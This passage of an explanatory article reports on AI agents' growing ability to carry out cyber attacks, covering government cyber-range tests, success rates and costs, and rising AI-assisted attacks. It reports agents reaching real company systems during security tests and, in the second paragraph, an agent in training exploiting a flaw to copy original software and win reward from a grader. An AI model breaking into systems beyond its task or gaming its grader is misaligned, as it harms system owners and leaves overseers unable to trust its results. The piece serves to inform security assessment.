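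The conditions were unusual because the agents had reduced safeguards, pooled their findings and used very large amounts of computing power. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of the cases at the four companies, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, which gives immediate feedback. At Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's agents combined exposed credentials with newly discovered flaws.

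OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward because the grader checked only the finished software. Training can therefore reward breaking into a system even without a verifier for intrusions, as long as the break-in leads to an answer that some other verifier accepts.

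### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on practice networks called cyber ranges. Such networks can supply some of the missing feedback because their builders can reset them and define success in advance. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

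AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose as the models received more compute, with no sign of levelling off.

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. If all 32 steps of the corporate attack were equally hard, a model would need to complete each step about 98.4% of the time, retries included, to succeed in 60% of attempts, and about 96.3% of the time to succeed in 30%. Small differences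 in reliability add up over a long attack, although ten attempts per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview was better. Steps also vary in difficulty, since Mythos Preview succeeded less often on the industrial attack, which has fewer steps.

Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

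| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high for an attack with no planted route. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They had no human help, but they also ran without the safeguards that apply in public use.

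Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, like that of an attacker with an existing foothold, though they still had no login details. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users. Its automatic security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. The models could therefore fail many times without anyone expelling them, and the result doesn't show whether they could have stayed hidden. AISI considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

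### How far this slows attackers

For most of 2026, the number of attacks supported the view that confirmation holds attackers back. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of early November, experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the discovery of flaws. If finding flaws had been the main obstacle, attacks should have risen too.

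The delay may also exist because attackers need time to adopt new tools and developers restricted access to some of the strongest models. Counts of attacks leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed.

The case against this view became stronger three weeks later, on November 24, when the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used widely available software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and exploited only known weaknesses. Such attackers don't need careful confirmation, because they can try these weaknesses on many organisations and continue wherever they get in.

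An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they breach can use generate-and-check again, with organisations as the candidates. If an attack has only a 5% chance of working on any one organisation, an attacker who tries 30 of them has a 79% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 100 has a 99% chance. A failed attack on one company usually does little to protect the next. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets can't spread their attempts across many organisations.

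Better models also need fewer retries, because each step is more likely to work the first time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate in its tests of full attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. But an agent may reliably complete the steps whose results it can see and still be unable to tell whether anyone is monitoring it.

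The difficulty of confirming that an intrusion worked therefore probably does little to slow criminals who will accept any poorly defended victim. It is a bigger obstacle for a spy who wants to stay hidden for months inside one well-monitored organisation, though how big depends largely on how quickly that organisation responds to alerts.
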